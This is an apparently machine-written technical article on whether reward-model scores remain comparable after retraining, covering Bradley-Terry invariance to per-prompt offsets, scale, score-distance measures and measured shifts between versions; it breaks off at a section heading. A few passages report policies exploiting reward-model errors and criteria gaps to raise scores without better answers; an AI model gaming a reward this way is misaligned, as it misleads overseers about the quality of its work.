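# Whether reward scores stay comparable when reward models are retrained

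## Reward models and the uses of their scores

A reward model is a machine-learning model that takes a prompt and a response and returns one number meant to reflect how good the response is. Its main use is in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a training method in which people compare responses, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and an algorithm then adjusts a language model, called the policy, so that its responses score higher. Developers also use the score to pick the best of several answers, filter training data, trigger safety checks and plot progress from month to month.

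When developers retrain a reward model, the new version can give the same answer a different score. How much harm this does depends on how the score was produced and what people use it for.

### How developers build a reward model

Developers usually start with a language model that already writes text. They add a small linear layer, the "head", which turns the model's internal state at the last token of the prompt and response into a single number. They then train the model on prompts with two responses each, one chosen and one rejected. People often choose the better response, but a language model can too. For *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) trained some of their reward models on about 270,000 pairs judged by GPT-4o.

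To turn such choices into scores, developers rely on the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical rule from 1952. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook, derives it from the assumption that every item $i$ has a hidden strength $p_i > 0$ and beats item $j$ with probability $p_i/(p_i+p_j)$. Writing each strength as $p_i = e^{r_i}$ and dividing through gives a formula in the scores $r$ alone. For two responses to one prompt it reads

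$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r_\theta(x,y_1) - r_\theta(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_1$ and $y_2$ are the two responses, and the left side is the probability that a judge prefers $y_1$. The reward model, with adjustable parameters $\theta$, gives response $y$ to prompt $x$ the score $r_\theta(x,y)$. The logistic function $\sigma$ turns the difference between the two scores into a probability. A difference of 0 gives 50%, 1 gives about 73%, and 3 gives about 95%.

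Training looks for the parameters that make the recorded choices most probable, which amounts to minimising the loss

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y_c,\,y_r)\sim D}\Big[\log \sigma\big(r_\theta(x,y_c) - r_\theta(x,y_r)\big)\Big],$$

where $D$ is the set of comparisons, $y_c$ the chosen response, $y_r$ the rejected one, and $\mathbb{E}$ the average over the set. If the chosen response scores one point above the rejected one, that pair adds about 0.31 to the sum behind the average. If it scores one point below, the pair adds about 1.31.

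Both formulas depend only on the difference between the scores of responses to the same prompt. A pair with scores of 2 and 1 has the same probability and loss as a pair with scores of −30 and −31. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) note in their survey, *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, that this objective constrains relative differences and does not require absolute scores.

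Common refinements keep this property. For InstructGPT, OpenAI had people rank four to nine responses per prompt, then split each ranking into pairs. For Llama 2, Meta subtracted a margin from the score difference inside the loss, so that a response rated 5 had to outscore one rated 2 by more than it had to outscore one with a similar rating. The margin ties the size of the gaps to the raters' scale but doesn't fix the overall level of the scores. Lambert reports that Meta dropped the margin for Llama 3 because the gains from it had shrunk.

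### Other kinds of scorer

Reward models trained on pairs are one of several kinds of model that assign scores. Some developers instead train by regression on annotators' numerical ratings, with a loss equal to the squared difference between the rating and the model's output. An answer rated 4 should then score near 4 in every version of the model, as long as the ratings keep their meaning. *WildReward* (2026) describes using a related method, ordinal regression, to learn ordered grades from real users' conversations with chatbots. An LLM judge is a general language model instructed to grade responses, either one at a time or side by side, so its scale depends on the wording of the instructions and on how the model tends to use the scale. When Malik and colleagues asked language models for ratings from 1 to 10, the models often gave several of the four candidate answers the same rating. Classifiers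 learn from single texts with labels such as "toxic" or "correct", and they return the probability that a label applies. If a classifier is well calibrated, the label is correct for about nine in ten of the texts to which it assigns 0.9.

*A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) describes a language model trained specifically as a judge. The model gives each of two responses an absolute helpfulness score and produces a forced ranking of the pair. Its training penalises scores for differing from their targets and for contradicting the ranking.

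All three alternatives use something outside the model to fix the level of a score, which training on pairs does not. New raters, new instructions or a new mix of labels can still change that level. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) assumes that independently trained judges can differ in offset (a constant added to scores) and in scale (a factor that multiplies score differences). It therefore subtracts one constant from each judge's scores and divides by another before comparing them.

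### Reasons for retraining

The best-studied reason is that a reward model learns from an early policy's responses, and reinforcement learning then changes the policy until its responses no longer resemble them. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) describes how the score then keeps rising while quality, as people judge it, stagnates or falls. The paper also shows that collecting more comparisons from the early policy does not generally fix this. Even with unlimited data of that kind, the reward model that best fits the early policy's responses usually fits the current policy's poorly.

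Their remedy is to retrain the reward model on the old comparisons, weighting each pair in proportion to how much more likely the current policy is to write those two responses than the early policy was. Ideally they would retrain after every policy update, but that would take too much computing power, so they retrain once per batch of updates. A single training run therefore uses several versions of the reward model.

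Other methods also build reward model retraining into the training loop. In *Mutual-Taught for Co-adapting Policy and Reward Models* (2025), each round has two policy updates and one reward model update. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) feeds information from the policy into the reward model during reinforcement learning. *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF* (2026) treats alternating policy and reward model training as a game between the two models, because each policy generates the data used to train the next reward model.

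New preference data are a more ordinary reason to retrain a reward model, and the gains can be large. Malik and colleagues trained reward models on two collections of comparisons, separately and together, and training on both gave the highest benchmark score for every base model on which they tried all three. With Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct, the score rose from about 64 with either collection alone to 73 with both.

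A team that moves its policy to a new base model also has a reason to build a new reward model, even if the old one still scores well on benchmarks. In the same work, reinforcement learning went markedly worse when the reward model came from a different model line than the policy. Malik and colleagues advise copying the training recipe of a good reward model instead of reusing the finished model.

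Developers also retrain reward models to fix errors that a policy has learned to exploit. Liu and colleagues cite work on scorers that grade answers against a written list of criteria, where policies gained points by exploiting gaps in the list without writing better answers. Closing such a gap is meant to change the scores of answers that exploited it, but it may also change the scores of other answers.

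A team that uses a company's hosted language model as a judge can get a new version without choosing to, when the provider updates the service. Researchers guard against this by naming dated snapshots, such as "gpt-4o-2024-08-06" and "claude-opus-4-20250514" in the results of *RewardBench 2*. They can keep using a snapshot only while the provider offers it.

### What each use requires of a score

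Some uses of reward scores compare responses to the same prompt (within-prompt comparison), and others compare responses to different prompts (cross-prompt comparison) or scores from different dates. Preference training provides direct evidence only for within-prompt comparisons.

Choosing among answers is the least demanding use of reward scores. In best-of-n sampling, the policy writes $n$ responses to a prompt and the system keeps the one with the highest score, so only the order of the scores matters. As *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* observes, adding the same constant to every score for a prompt cannot change which response wins, nor can any rescaling that preserves their order. Retraining therefore does no harm here unless it changes the order of the responses.

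Reinforcement learning asks for more than an order. In the standard set-up that Ackermann and colleagues describe, the policy maximises the average of

$$r_\theta(x,y) - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_1(\cdot \mid x)\big),$$

where $\pi$ is the policy in training, $\pi_1$ the policy at the start, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ (the Kullback-Leibler divergence) a measure of how far the two have moved apart, and $\beta > 0$ the weight of the penalty for moving. Adding a constant to all scores for one prompt leaves the best policy the same. Doubling all score differences does not, because the penalty then counts for half as much. So this objective needs a steady scale for differences within a prompt, while it can do without a common level across prompts.

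Teams filter datasets by reward score in two ways. In rejection sampling, a team generates several responses per prompt and keeps the best for further training, which again requires only a ranking of the responses to each prompt. A team may instead keep every response in a large collection that scores above a fixed threshold. This works only if a score of 2 means the same for an answer about tax law as for a poem. If the team scored part of the collection last year and the rest with a newer version of the reward model, the two versions must also share a scale.

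A safety check usually has no second response to compare with. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (Roitman, 2026), a guide for practitioners, lists "Is this generated response safe to display?" among the quick, bounded decisions that software has to make. The system compares the response's score with a fixed threshold to decide whether to accept, reject or flag it. This works only if a given score means the same thing for every prompt and on every date. Classifiers suit this job better than Bradley-Terry reward models do, because their output is at least meant to be a probability.

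Charting an average reward score over months requires a common scale. If one version of the reward model scores the same prompts each month, much of the variation between prompts cancels out, because prompts that get high scores whatever the answer get them every month. After a new version replaces it, a change in the average mixes a change in the policy with a change in the scorer. Researchers who compare different reward models already treat such averages with caution. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (Ghazaryan and Dönmez, 2026) measures the gap between preferred and rejected responses but uses it only for summaries within a model, because each model has its own scale. To compare models, the paper counts how often each one ranks a given response first, which rescaling cannot change.

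### What accuracy benchmarks measure

Developers commonly check a new reward model on a benchmark, and the best-known benchmarks test how it ranks responses to the same prompt. *Evaluating Reward Models for Language Modeling* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024) introduced RewardBench, a set of prompts that each have one chosen and one rejected response, covering chat, safety, reasoning and other areas. The reward model scores each response separately, and the benchmark reports the percentage of prompts for which the chosen response gets the higher score. Guessing gives 50%.

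RewardBench 2 is harder than the original, and Malik and colleagues found that models scored about 20 points lower on it. Most of its nearly 1,900 prompts come with one correct and three incorrect responses, so guessing gives 25% on those. One of its six parts, Ties, also takes the size of score gaps into account. It uses questions with many right answers, such as "Name a color of the rainbow", and checks whether every right answer outscores every wrong one and whether the gap between right and wrong answers exceeds the spread among the right ones. Because the gap and the spread are measured within the same prompt, adding a constant to all the scores or stretching their scale doesn't change the result.

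The benchmark is a sensible test of reward models for best-of-n sampling. Across 113 reward models, Malik and colleagues found a correlation of 0.87 between the benchmark score and the quality of the answers each model picked out of 16. Benchmark scores were less closely related to results in reinforcement learning, where reward models scoring anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 produced similarly good policies, provided they suited the policy's lineage and training prompts.

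Benchmark results do not depend on the level of the scores, so two versions of a reward model can do equally well on a benchmark and differ in the level of every score. The developer Skywork released two versions of a 27-billion-parameter reward model that reach 75.8 and 75.3 on RewardBench 2. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) measured the two versions' average scores for the same one-token answers to one prompt as −30.4 and −9.3. When Malik and colleagues compared how different reward models scored the same responses, they converted the scores to ranks within each prompt because they considered raw rewards not meaningfully comparable across models.

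A benchmark result thus tests only some uses of a score. If a new version adds five points to every score, a best-of-16 system still chooses the same answers, but a safety monitor with a fixed threshold may start to pass or block almost everything. Whether scores stay comparable after retraining therefore depends on which property of the scores is being compared and which decision they are used for.

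## What preference training leaves undetermined

Take a reward model trained on preferences and add a number $c(x)$ to each of its scores. The number can differ from prompt to prompt, but all responses to one prompt get the same one. With $r'(x,y) = r(x,y) + c(x)$, any two responses to the same prompt satisfy

$$r'(x,y_1) - r'(x,y_2) = r(x,y_1) + c(x) - r(x,y_2) - c(x) = r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2).$$

Adding the same constant to the reward scores of all responses to a prompt doesn't change the differences between those scores. The Bradley-Terry loss depends only on these differences, and pairwise accuracy depends only on their signs, so neither changes. Best-of-n selection also picks the same response, because the order of the scores is unchanged.

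*Poolwise* (Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, 2026) gives this proof for any function $c$ that is constant across the responses to a prompt. For example, $c$ could be 10 for tax questions and −40 for requests for poems. Lambert mentions the special case of a global offset, where $c$ is the same for every prompt. A team can undo a global offset by subtracting one number from every score, but to undo an offset that varies by prompt, it needs a separate number for each prompt, including prompts that no user has sent yet.

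### Two versions that agree on every preference

Suppose version 1 of a reward model scores three answers to prompt A and three answers to prompt B. Version 2 scores each answer to A 2.5 points lower and each answer to B 1.5 points higher.

| | Answers to A | Answers to B | Average | Answers scoring at least 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Version 1 | 1, 2, 3 | −1, 0, 1 | 1.0 | 4 |
| Version 2 | −1.5, −0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 1.5, 2.5 | 0.5 | 2 |

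Both versions score the best answer to each prompt one point above the second-best, so both predict that people prefer it about 73% of the time. Their predictions also match for every other pair of answers to the same prompt, and they pick the same best answers. But a cutoff of 1 keeps all three answers to A and one answer to B under version 1, and no answers to A and two answers to B under version 2. The average score falls from 1.0 to 0.5, although the answers are the same.

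Adding the same constant to every version 2 score cannot fix this. Adding 0.5 brings the average back to 1.0, and the cutoff again keeps four answers, but they are now one answer to A and all three answers to B, so two of the original four have dropped out. A team that checked only the average and the number of answers kept would miss the change. Keeping a fixed share of the answers doesn't help either, because the top two of the six are both answers to A under version 1 and both answers to B under version 2.

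### Why there is one free constant per prompt

Preference data form a graph in which each response is a point and each comparison is an arrow from the loser to the winner. *ResponseRank* (2025) cites the classical result that, for a fixed set of items, the Bradley-Terry model determines scores up to one additive constant if the graph is strongly connected, meaning that a path of arrows leads from every item to every other. If every comparison is between responses to the same prompt, the graph splits into a separate part for each prompt, and each part has its own constant. *ResponseRank* likewise concludes that training data with no comparisons between two subject areas give no basis for comparing scores across them.

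However, a reward model computes all its scores from text with one network, rather than storing a separate score for each response. This could in principle link the scores of otherwise unconnected groups of responses. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024) study this case in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*. They assume that a known function turns each prompt and response into a list of numbers (an embedding) and that the true reward varies smoothly with the embedding. They then prove that, with enough comparisons and successful training, a neural network's score differences converge to the true differences, which they summarize as convergence to the real reward "up to an additive constant".

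The theorem bounds the average error over pairs drawn in the same way as the training pairs, so it may leave more than a global offset undetermined. Sun and colleagues point out that their framework does not require the two responses in a pair to share a prompt. The result covers differences between prompts if the training pairs span prompts, but if every pair shares a prompt, it covers only differences within prompts, and each prompt can still have its own constant $c(x)$. Smoothness doesn't remove this freedom, since $c(x)$ can vary smoothly from one kind of prompt to another. The bound also loosens for pairs that are far apart in reward, because the logistic function is nearly flat there and a small error in the probability corresponds to a large error in the score.

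A single comparison across prompts would distinguish the two versions in the example. Version 1 gives the weakest answer to A and the best answer to B the same score, so it predicts an even split. Version 2 puts them four points apart and predicts that people will choose the answer to A about 2% of the time. Sun and colleagues argue for collecting such comparisons for a different reason: responses to different prompts tend to differ more in quality, so annotators label them correctly more often. People may still find it odd to judge whether an answer about taxes is better than a poem.

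### Scale is not free in the same way

Multiplying every score by two changes the training loss, even though it preserves every ranking. If people choose one response over another 73% of the time, a score gap of 1 predicts that rate and gives an average loss of about 0.58. A gap of 2 predicts 88% and gives an average loss of about 0.66. With a fixed logistic function and enough repeated labels, the data therefore favour one scale.

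Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) prove a general version of this in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*. They ask which reward functions remain possible after a learner has seen unlimited data of a given type. If labellers always choose the better option, the data show only how the options rank, so any positive rescaling of the rewards fits equally well. If labellers make mistakes at the rate the logistic function predicts, the frequency of mistakes also shows how far apart two options are, so noisy comparisons carry more information than perfect ones. This result requires exact choice probabilities for every pair and labellers whose errors follow the assumed formula, and Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that neither condition holds exactly in practice.

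The scale that best fits the data measures quality relative to the labellers' noise. *The Missing Coefficients* (2026), which models a person's reward as a weighted sum, shows that the weights and the noise level affect choice probabilities only through their ratio. The paper separates them by requiring the weights to sum to one. An ordinary reward model fixes the noise level instead. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) shows that the Bradley-Terry model is a special case of a broader family, with the noise set to a standard size. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) explains that if a model learns a separate noise level for each response, multiplying all scores and noise levels by the same factor leaves every predicted preference unchanged, so the data no longer determine the scale.

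If a team replaces its labellers with more consistent ones, score gaps should grow even though the responses are the same. In *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025), doubling the noise of simulated labellers is equivalent to halving every difference in quality, so their accuracy on a pair they had labelled correctly 90% of the time drops to 75%. For a reward model trained on those labels, the best-fitting score gap for that pair would shrink from 2.2 points to 1.1.

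Cleaning the data should have a similar effect. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2025) describes an NVIDIA dataset in which three to five people compared most pairs of responses. The team averaged the three most similar judgements for each pair, discarded pairs where even those three differed widely, and then discarded pairs with no clear preference. Agreement rose from 0.49 to 0.88 on a statistic where 1 is perfect. The team wanted better labels, but the filtering also removed much of the disagreement that would otherwise keep score gaps small.

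Adding a margin to the loss, as Meta did for Llama 2, also stretches the scale. For a pair on which people split 73 to 27, a margin of 1 raises the best-fitting score gap from 1 to about 1.65. Penalties on large scores shrink the scale, so two versions trained on the same comparisons with different settings can end up on different scales.

Most datasets also contain only one label per pair. Sun and colleagues note that each response typically appears in a single comparison, so the data record which response won but never a 73-to-27 split. A large network may then learn to rank every training pair correctly. When the pairs are separable in this way, no finite scale minimizes the loss, because the loss on a correctly ranked pair keeps falling as the reward gap grows and never reaches zero. It is 0.13 at a gap of 2 and 0.007 at a gap of 5. The final scale therefore depends on when training stops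 and on any penalties the team has added.

*On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment* (Hong, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports this kind of growth in reward models trained on about 51,000 preference pairs. The head of a reward model computes each response's score from an internal state. The distance between the states for chosen and rejected responses kept increasing through a full pass over the data, as did its spread. Stopping halfway would have given smaller typical gaps from the same data and starting model.

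### How ratings fix the level

A reward model trained by regression on ratings has much less freedom. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski split its squared error for one prompt into two parts. If $e_j$ is the model's score for response $j$ minus that response's rating, and $\bar e$ is the average of these errors over the $n$ responses to the prompt, then

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_j e_j^2 = \frac{1}{n}\sum_j (e_j-\bar e)^2 + \bar e^{\,2}.$$

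Adding a constant to the prompt's scores doesn't change the first part but does change the second, which is smallest when the average score equals the average rating. If raters had given the six answers in the example ratings equal to their version 1 scores, version 2 would have a squared error of 6.25 on every answer to A and 2.25 on every answer to B, and training would push its scores back towards version 1.

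To test whether the second part matters, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski trained small reward models on human helpfulness ratings from 0 to 4 for responses to 5,239 prompts. One group of models learned from the correct average rating for each prompt, another from averages shuffled between prompts, and a third from differences within prompts alone. Each model then selected the top 30% of responses to 1,123 new prompts. At the larger of two model sizes, the group with correct averages selected responses that people had rated 0.12 points higher than those selected by the group without averages. But the group without averages was slightly more accurate at ranking responses to the same prompt (76.1% against 75.3%), so a team choosing by accuracy alone would have picked the model that was worse at selecting responses.

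Ratings also make scores easier to interpret. Wang and colleagues report that their regression models' scores usually stay between 0 and 4, where 4 means perfectly helpful and 0 means not helpful. Their best Bradley-Terry model scored RewardBench responses from −33.5 to 2.65. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* uses a different kind of absolute label, the probability that a response's quality exceeds each of two fixed thresholds. These two probabilities are enough to determine the response's score and noise level.

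The prompt level that a regression model learns depends on its labels, so it can change when the labels do. About a quarter of the variation in the HelpSteer ratings that Modrzejewski and Radzikowski used lay between prompts, compared with almost none in a later collection, HelpSteer2. The two collections differ in their responses, raters and instructions, so the cause is unclear. But a regression model retrained on the newer ratings would learn different prompt levels, because fitting them would reduce its loss.

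### What different changes preserve

Skalse and colleagues' partial-identifiability paper treats a type of training data as sufficient for a given use if all the reward functions that fit the data equally well give the same result in that use. In the example, versions 1 and 2 fit any set of within-prompt preferences equally well. Such preferences suffice for best-of-n, where both versions give the same result, but not for a cutoff, where their results differ.

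The same test can be applied to other changes between versions:

| Change to the scores | Bradley-Terry loss | Best-of-n choice | Order across prompts | Answers above a fixed cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add one constant to all scores | same | same | same | can change |
| Add a different constant for each prompt | same | same | can change | can change |
| Multiply all scores by one positive factor | changes | same | same | can change |
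| Apply one increasing function to all scores | usually changes | same | same | can change |
| Reorder responses to the same prompt | usually changes | can change | can change | can change |

A global offset preserves the most and reordering the least, but how the changes in between rank depends on how the scores are used. Selecting the top 30% of a pool works equally well after rescaling but not after prompt-dependent offsets. Reinforcement learning with a fixed penalty for moving away from the starting policy tolerates prompt-dependent offsets but not rescaling.

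If a single increasing function maps the old scores to the new ones, a new cutoff can keep exactly the same answers. If retraining instead shifts the scores by an amount that depends on the prompt, there may be no such cutoff. For example, version 2 gives its lowest score to an answer that version 1 kept, so any cutoff low enough to keep that answer keeps all six answers.

Sun and colleagues argue that a reward model needs to recover the true reward only up to an increasing function, because its purpose is to find good responses. That is enough for best-of-n, but not for reinforcement learning with a penalty or any other use that depends on the score's actual value. Retraining doesn't guarantee even a stable order. When Modrzejewski and Radzikowski retrained two of their rating-based models with the recorded settings, the new models agreed with the originals on the order of responses to the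 same prompt only 81% to 85% of the time.

### Distances that ignore harmless differences

Reinforcement learning researchers have built measures of the distance between two reward functions, and these measures deliberately ignore some of the changes in the table. Subtracting one function from the other would not work because, as Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023) point out in *STARC*, a reward function and a large multiple of it have very different values but rank all policies identically. A tiny reward function and its negative also rank policies in opposite orders, even though their values are almost the same.

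Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, introduced the Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison, or EPIC. It treats two reward functions as equivalent if

$$R_2(s,a,t) = k\,R_1(s,a,t) + \gamma\,\Phi(t) - \Phi(s), \qquad k > 0,$$

where an agent takes action $a$ in state $s$ and arrives in state $t$, $\gamma$ is the discount on future reward, and $\Phi$ is any bounded function of the state. The terms with $\Phi$ are called potential shaping, and they never change which policies are best. For a language model that answers a prompt in a single step, the first state is the prompt. If $\Phi$ is zero at the end, only $-\Phi(x)$ remains, which is a prompt-dependent offset.

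EPIC first removes the shaping. In the single-step case, this means subtracting from each score the average score of a set of reference responses to the same prompt. The EPIC distance is $\sqrt{(1-\rho)/2}$, where $\rho$ is the correlation between the two sets of adjusted scores. It runs from 0 to 1 and ignores any remaining difference in offset or scale. In the two-prompt example, with the three answers as references, the scores from both versions become −1, 0, 1 on each prompt. The correlation is 1 and the distance is 0, although a cutoff of 1 on the original scores keeps four answers under one version and two under the other.

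Gleave and colleagues prove that a small EPIC distance between two reward functions limits how much reward a policy loses if it is trained on the wrong one, provided the comparison covers the situations the policies reach. *STARC* criticises this guarantee for covering only optimal policies, and proposes a family of distances with upper and lower bounds that cover all pairs of policies. STARC distances also ignore reward differences that average out over the possible next states, but such differences do not arise when the response fixes the next state. Two reward functions have a STARC distance of zero exactly when they rank all policies in the same order.

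EPIC's averaging step requires scores for inputs unlike the training data, and *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) notes that a learned reward can be inaccurate on such inputs. With good reference responses, distances like EPIC's could still help a team check whether a new reward model ranks policies similarly to the old one. They cannot show whether an old score cutoff still works, because they discard the offset and scale that the cutoff depends on.

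### The argument against comparing raw scores

The case against comparing the raw scores of two preference-trained versions can be set out in steps:

1. Each training comparison involves two responses to the same prompt.
2. The Bradley-Terry loss depends only on the difference between their scores.
3. Therefore any version fits the comparisons exactly as well as another version with a different constant for each prompt.
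4. Retraining includes nothing that ties the new constants to the old ones.
5. Cutoffs, filters across prompts and average scores depend on those constants.

A change in a raw score when a reward model is retrained is therefore not, by itself, evidence of a change in quality. The scale of the scores can also change with the labels and the length of training. Two versions may still happen to agree closely, but preference training does not guarantee it.

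Training on comparisons across prompts or on absolute ratings would undermine step 1. Most objections are to step 4. One is that networks' prompt constants are not random, and the evidence supports this. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski tested six released reward models, three of them trained only on preferences, by using each to select the top 30% of a pool of rated responses. Subtracting each prompt's average score on reference responses made the selection worse for all six, so the prompt levels contained useful information. Wang and colleagues' advice to use Bradley-Terry models only for relative filtering is therefore too strict for a single version. But the levels can be useful in each of two versions and still differ between them, and the preference loss gives no reason to expect them to match.

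Continuing to train the old model instead of starting afresh should help at first, because the new version begins with the old scores and the loss doesn't reward shifting all of a prompt's scores together. But the same network scores every response, so an update that widens the gap on one prompt also moves scores on others. Wang and colleagues' best model began as a regression model with scores between 0 and 4, went through Bradley-Terry training, and ended with scores from −33.5 to 2.65. This is an extreme case, since the team changed the loss and then multiplied the change in the model's weights by about 1.5, but starting from a well-anchored model did not preserve the scale.

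Keeping the old output head fixed does even less. Hong and colleagues found that the length of the head's weight vector stays close to 1 after training anyway, in four models each trained with four random seeds. The growth happens in the internal states that feed into the head, which can still change when the head is frozen.

Some teams add a centring penalty, which pulls scores towards zero during training. Hong and colleagues propose penalising the squared average score of a training batch. This can remove a global offset, but both versions of the reward model in the example incur no penalty once their scores average zero, and they still differ from each other in how they score the two prompts. Fan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Reward Modeling without Human Supervision*, penalise the square of every score instead. This constrains each prompt's level because, for given score gaps,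 the penalty is smallest when the chosen response's score and the average rejected score are equally far from zero. The zero point then depends on which responses the training data contain, so a version retrained on better responses can give an unchanged answer a lower score.

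## How far scores and rankings move when a scorer is replaced

The mathematics of preference training shows which changes are possible between two versions of a reward model, but finding out how large they are requires measurements on real versions. The average score is a poor first measure because it can stay the same while many items change rank.

### Level, order and resolution

Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, describe version $v$ of a scorer with the formula

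$$s_v(x) = g_v\big(w_v \cdot z(x) + b_v\big).$$

Here $x$ is an item, such as a research proposal, and $z(x)$ lists assessments of it, for example of its soundness and novelty. The weights $w_v$ determine how much each assessment counts, $b_v$ is an offset, and the increasing function $g_v$ turns the total into a score. A new version can change the offset, the weights or the function.

Suppose the old version's score is a weighted sum, with a weight of 0.8 for soundness and 0.2 for novelty. A careful but unoriginal proposal rated 6 for soundness and 2 for novelty scores 5.2, while an original but shaky one rated 4 for soundness and 5 for novelty scores 4.2.

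| Change | What the new version does | Careful proposal | Original proposal | Observation that reveals it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 5.2 | 4.2 | |
| Level | Raises the offset by 0.5 | 5.7 | 4.7 | The average moves and the order stays the same |
| Order | Weights both assessments at 0.5 | 4.0 | 4.5 | Items trade places |
| Resolution | Flattens $g$, so that both totals round to 6 | 6 | 6 | Scores pile up on one value |

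Zhang and Yang call a level change a change of "origin". After such a change, a team can convert old scores into new ones. The conversion exists whenever the new weights are a positive multiple $c$ of the old ones, and it is

$$h(s) = g_{\text{new}}\big(c\,(g_{\text{old}}^{-1}(s) - b_{\text{old}}) + b_{\text{new}}\big).$$

This works backwards from the old score to the old weighted total, then applies the new version's settings to that total.

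No such conversion exists for the change of weights in the table. A proposal with 5 for soundness and 6 for novelty has an old score of 5.2, the same as the careful proposal. With equal weights, it scores 5.5 and the careful proposal scores 4.0. Any function of the old score gives both proposals the same new score, so it is wrong for at least one of them. Zhang and Yang prove that if the new weights are not a positive multiple of the old ones, and the items vary enough, some pairs always switch order.

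Whether a change counts as a level change or an order change also depends on which items a team compares. If a new scorer shifts all responses to the same prompt equally, but by an amount that differs between prompts, the ranking within each prompt stays the same, but the ranking of responses pooled across many prompts can change.

### Ten reward heads on one language model

Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2024), in *Risk-Aware Alignment Must Incorporate Reward Uncertainty*, measured how much ten reward models disagree after training on the same set of about 50,000 preference pairs. They trained Gemma-2B-IT, a small Google language model, with a single reward head. They then froze the language model, attached nine more heads, and trained only the heads for another half pass over the data. Each head scored responses from RewardBench on a scale from 1 to 20.

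For each prompt, they calculated the variance across the ten heads of the chosen response's score and of the gap between the chosen and rejected responses' scores. The table gives the square root of the average variance, which is a typical standard deviation in points.

| Part of RewardBench | Spread of the gap | Spread of the chosen response's score |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 0.3 | 2.2 |
| Chat-Hard | 0.9 | 2.2 |
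| Safety | 1.2 | 2.4 |
| Chat | 1.5 | 2.1 |

On reasoning prompts, the heads give the same answer quite different scores, but the gap between its score and the alternative's is nearly the same across heads. This gap varies much less than a single score does, whereas it would vary more if a head's deviations on the two responses were unrelated. Most of the disagreement is therefore an offset that both responses share. On chat prompts, however, the gap itself has a standard deviation of about 1.5 points, which is enough to reverse some close pairs.

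Subtracting one response's score from the other's removes both global and prompt-dependent offsets, so these figures don't show which kind of offset the heads differ by.

The ten heads all use the same frozen internal states, so they share one $z$ in the formula and differ only in their weights. A full retrain also changes the internal states, so it can change the ranking in more ways. Because the added heads trained only briefly, part of the spread may come from their starting weights.

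### The same preferences on a different base model

When a team moves to a new base model, the order of responses changes as well. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) trained reward models from Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B on the same comparisons, with the same Bradley-Terry loss and settings. Each reward model scored every token in its vocabulary as an answer to the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The researchers compared how each model ranked words about individual goals, such as "success" and "freedom", and words about relationships, such as "love" and "friends", using word lists from a psychological dictionary.

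The Llama-based reward model ranked the words about individual goals higher than the Gemma-based one did, and the words about relationships lower. In training on about 77,000 comparisons, the difference narrowed early, levelled off about a third of the way through, and never closed. In further runs on a larger dataset, offsetting the difference took roughly 100,000 comparisons. Reward models built on a third base, Qwen 2.5 3B, still differed from the others after that many.

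Christian and colleagues found the same pattern in the probabilities that Llama and Gemma assign to these words before any reward training. The difference therefore comes from the base models, and training on preference comparisons only partly removes it. A team that reuses its old preference data on a new base model is still likely to get different rankings.

The pattern also appears in ten leading published reward models. Averaged over many wordings of the question, the ten highest-scoring words from the Gemma-based models included five about relationships and none about individual goals. The Llama-based models averaged 3.7 about relationships and 2.3 about individual goals. A best-of-n system choosing among such words would often pick a different answer if its reward model were switched from one base model to the other. Most real answers are longer than one word, though, and the analysis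 uses ranks, so it does not measure the level of the scores.

Rankings also keep changing within a single training run. The standard measure of agreement between two rankings is Kendall's τ, the share of pairs they put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. It is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. Between step 4,000 and the final step, 9,578, τ was about 0.75 for the Llama-based reward model and 0.85 for the Gemma-based one. This means that roughly one pair of words in eight changed order in the Llama-based model, and one in thirteen in the Gemma-based one.

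The difference in accuracy between two reward models is a lower limit on the share of pairs they order differently. Ahrabian, Jandaghi and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling*, trained reward models from 40 language models on the same preference data, tuning the learning rate for each. The best base models improved RewardBench scores by up to 14% over a Llama model of similar size. The base model's training stage also matters. A reward model built on the raw Llama 3.1 8B ranked 64.7% of the safety pairs correctly, and one built on the instruction-tuned version ranked 84.6% correctly, so the two must order at least 19.9% of those pairs differently.

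Skywork's two 27-billion-parameter reward models come closer to an ordinary update, because both use Gemma 2 as their base. The 21-point difference between their average scores is large, but it comes from a single prompt and may not be the same on others. The averages also don't show whether the two models rank any of the answers differently.

### Three replacements of an LLM judge

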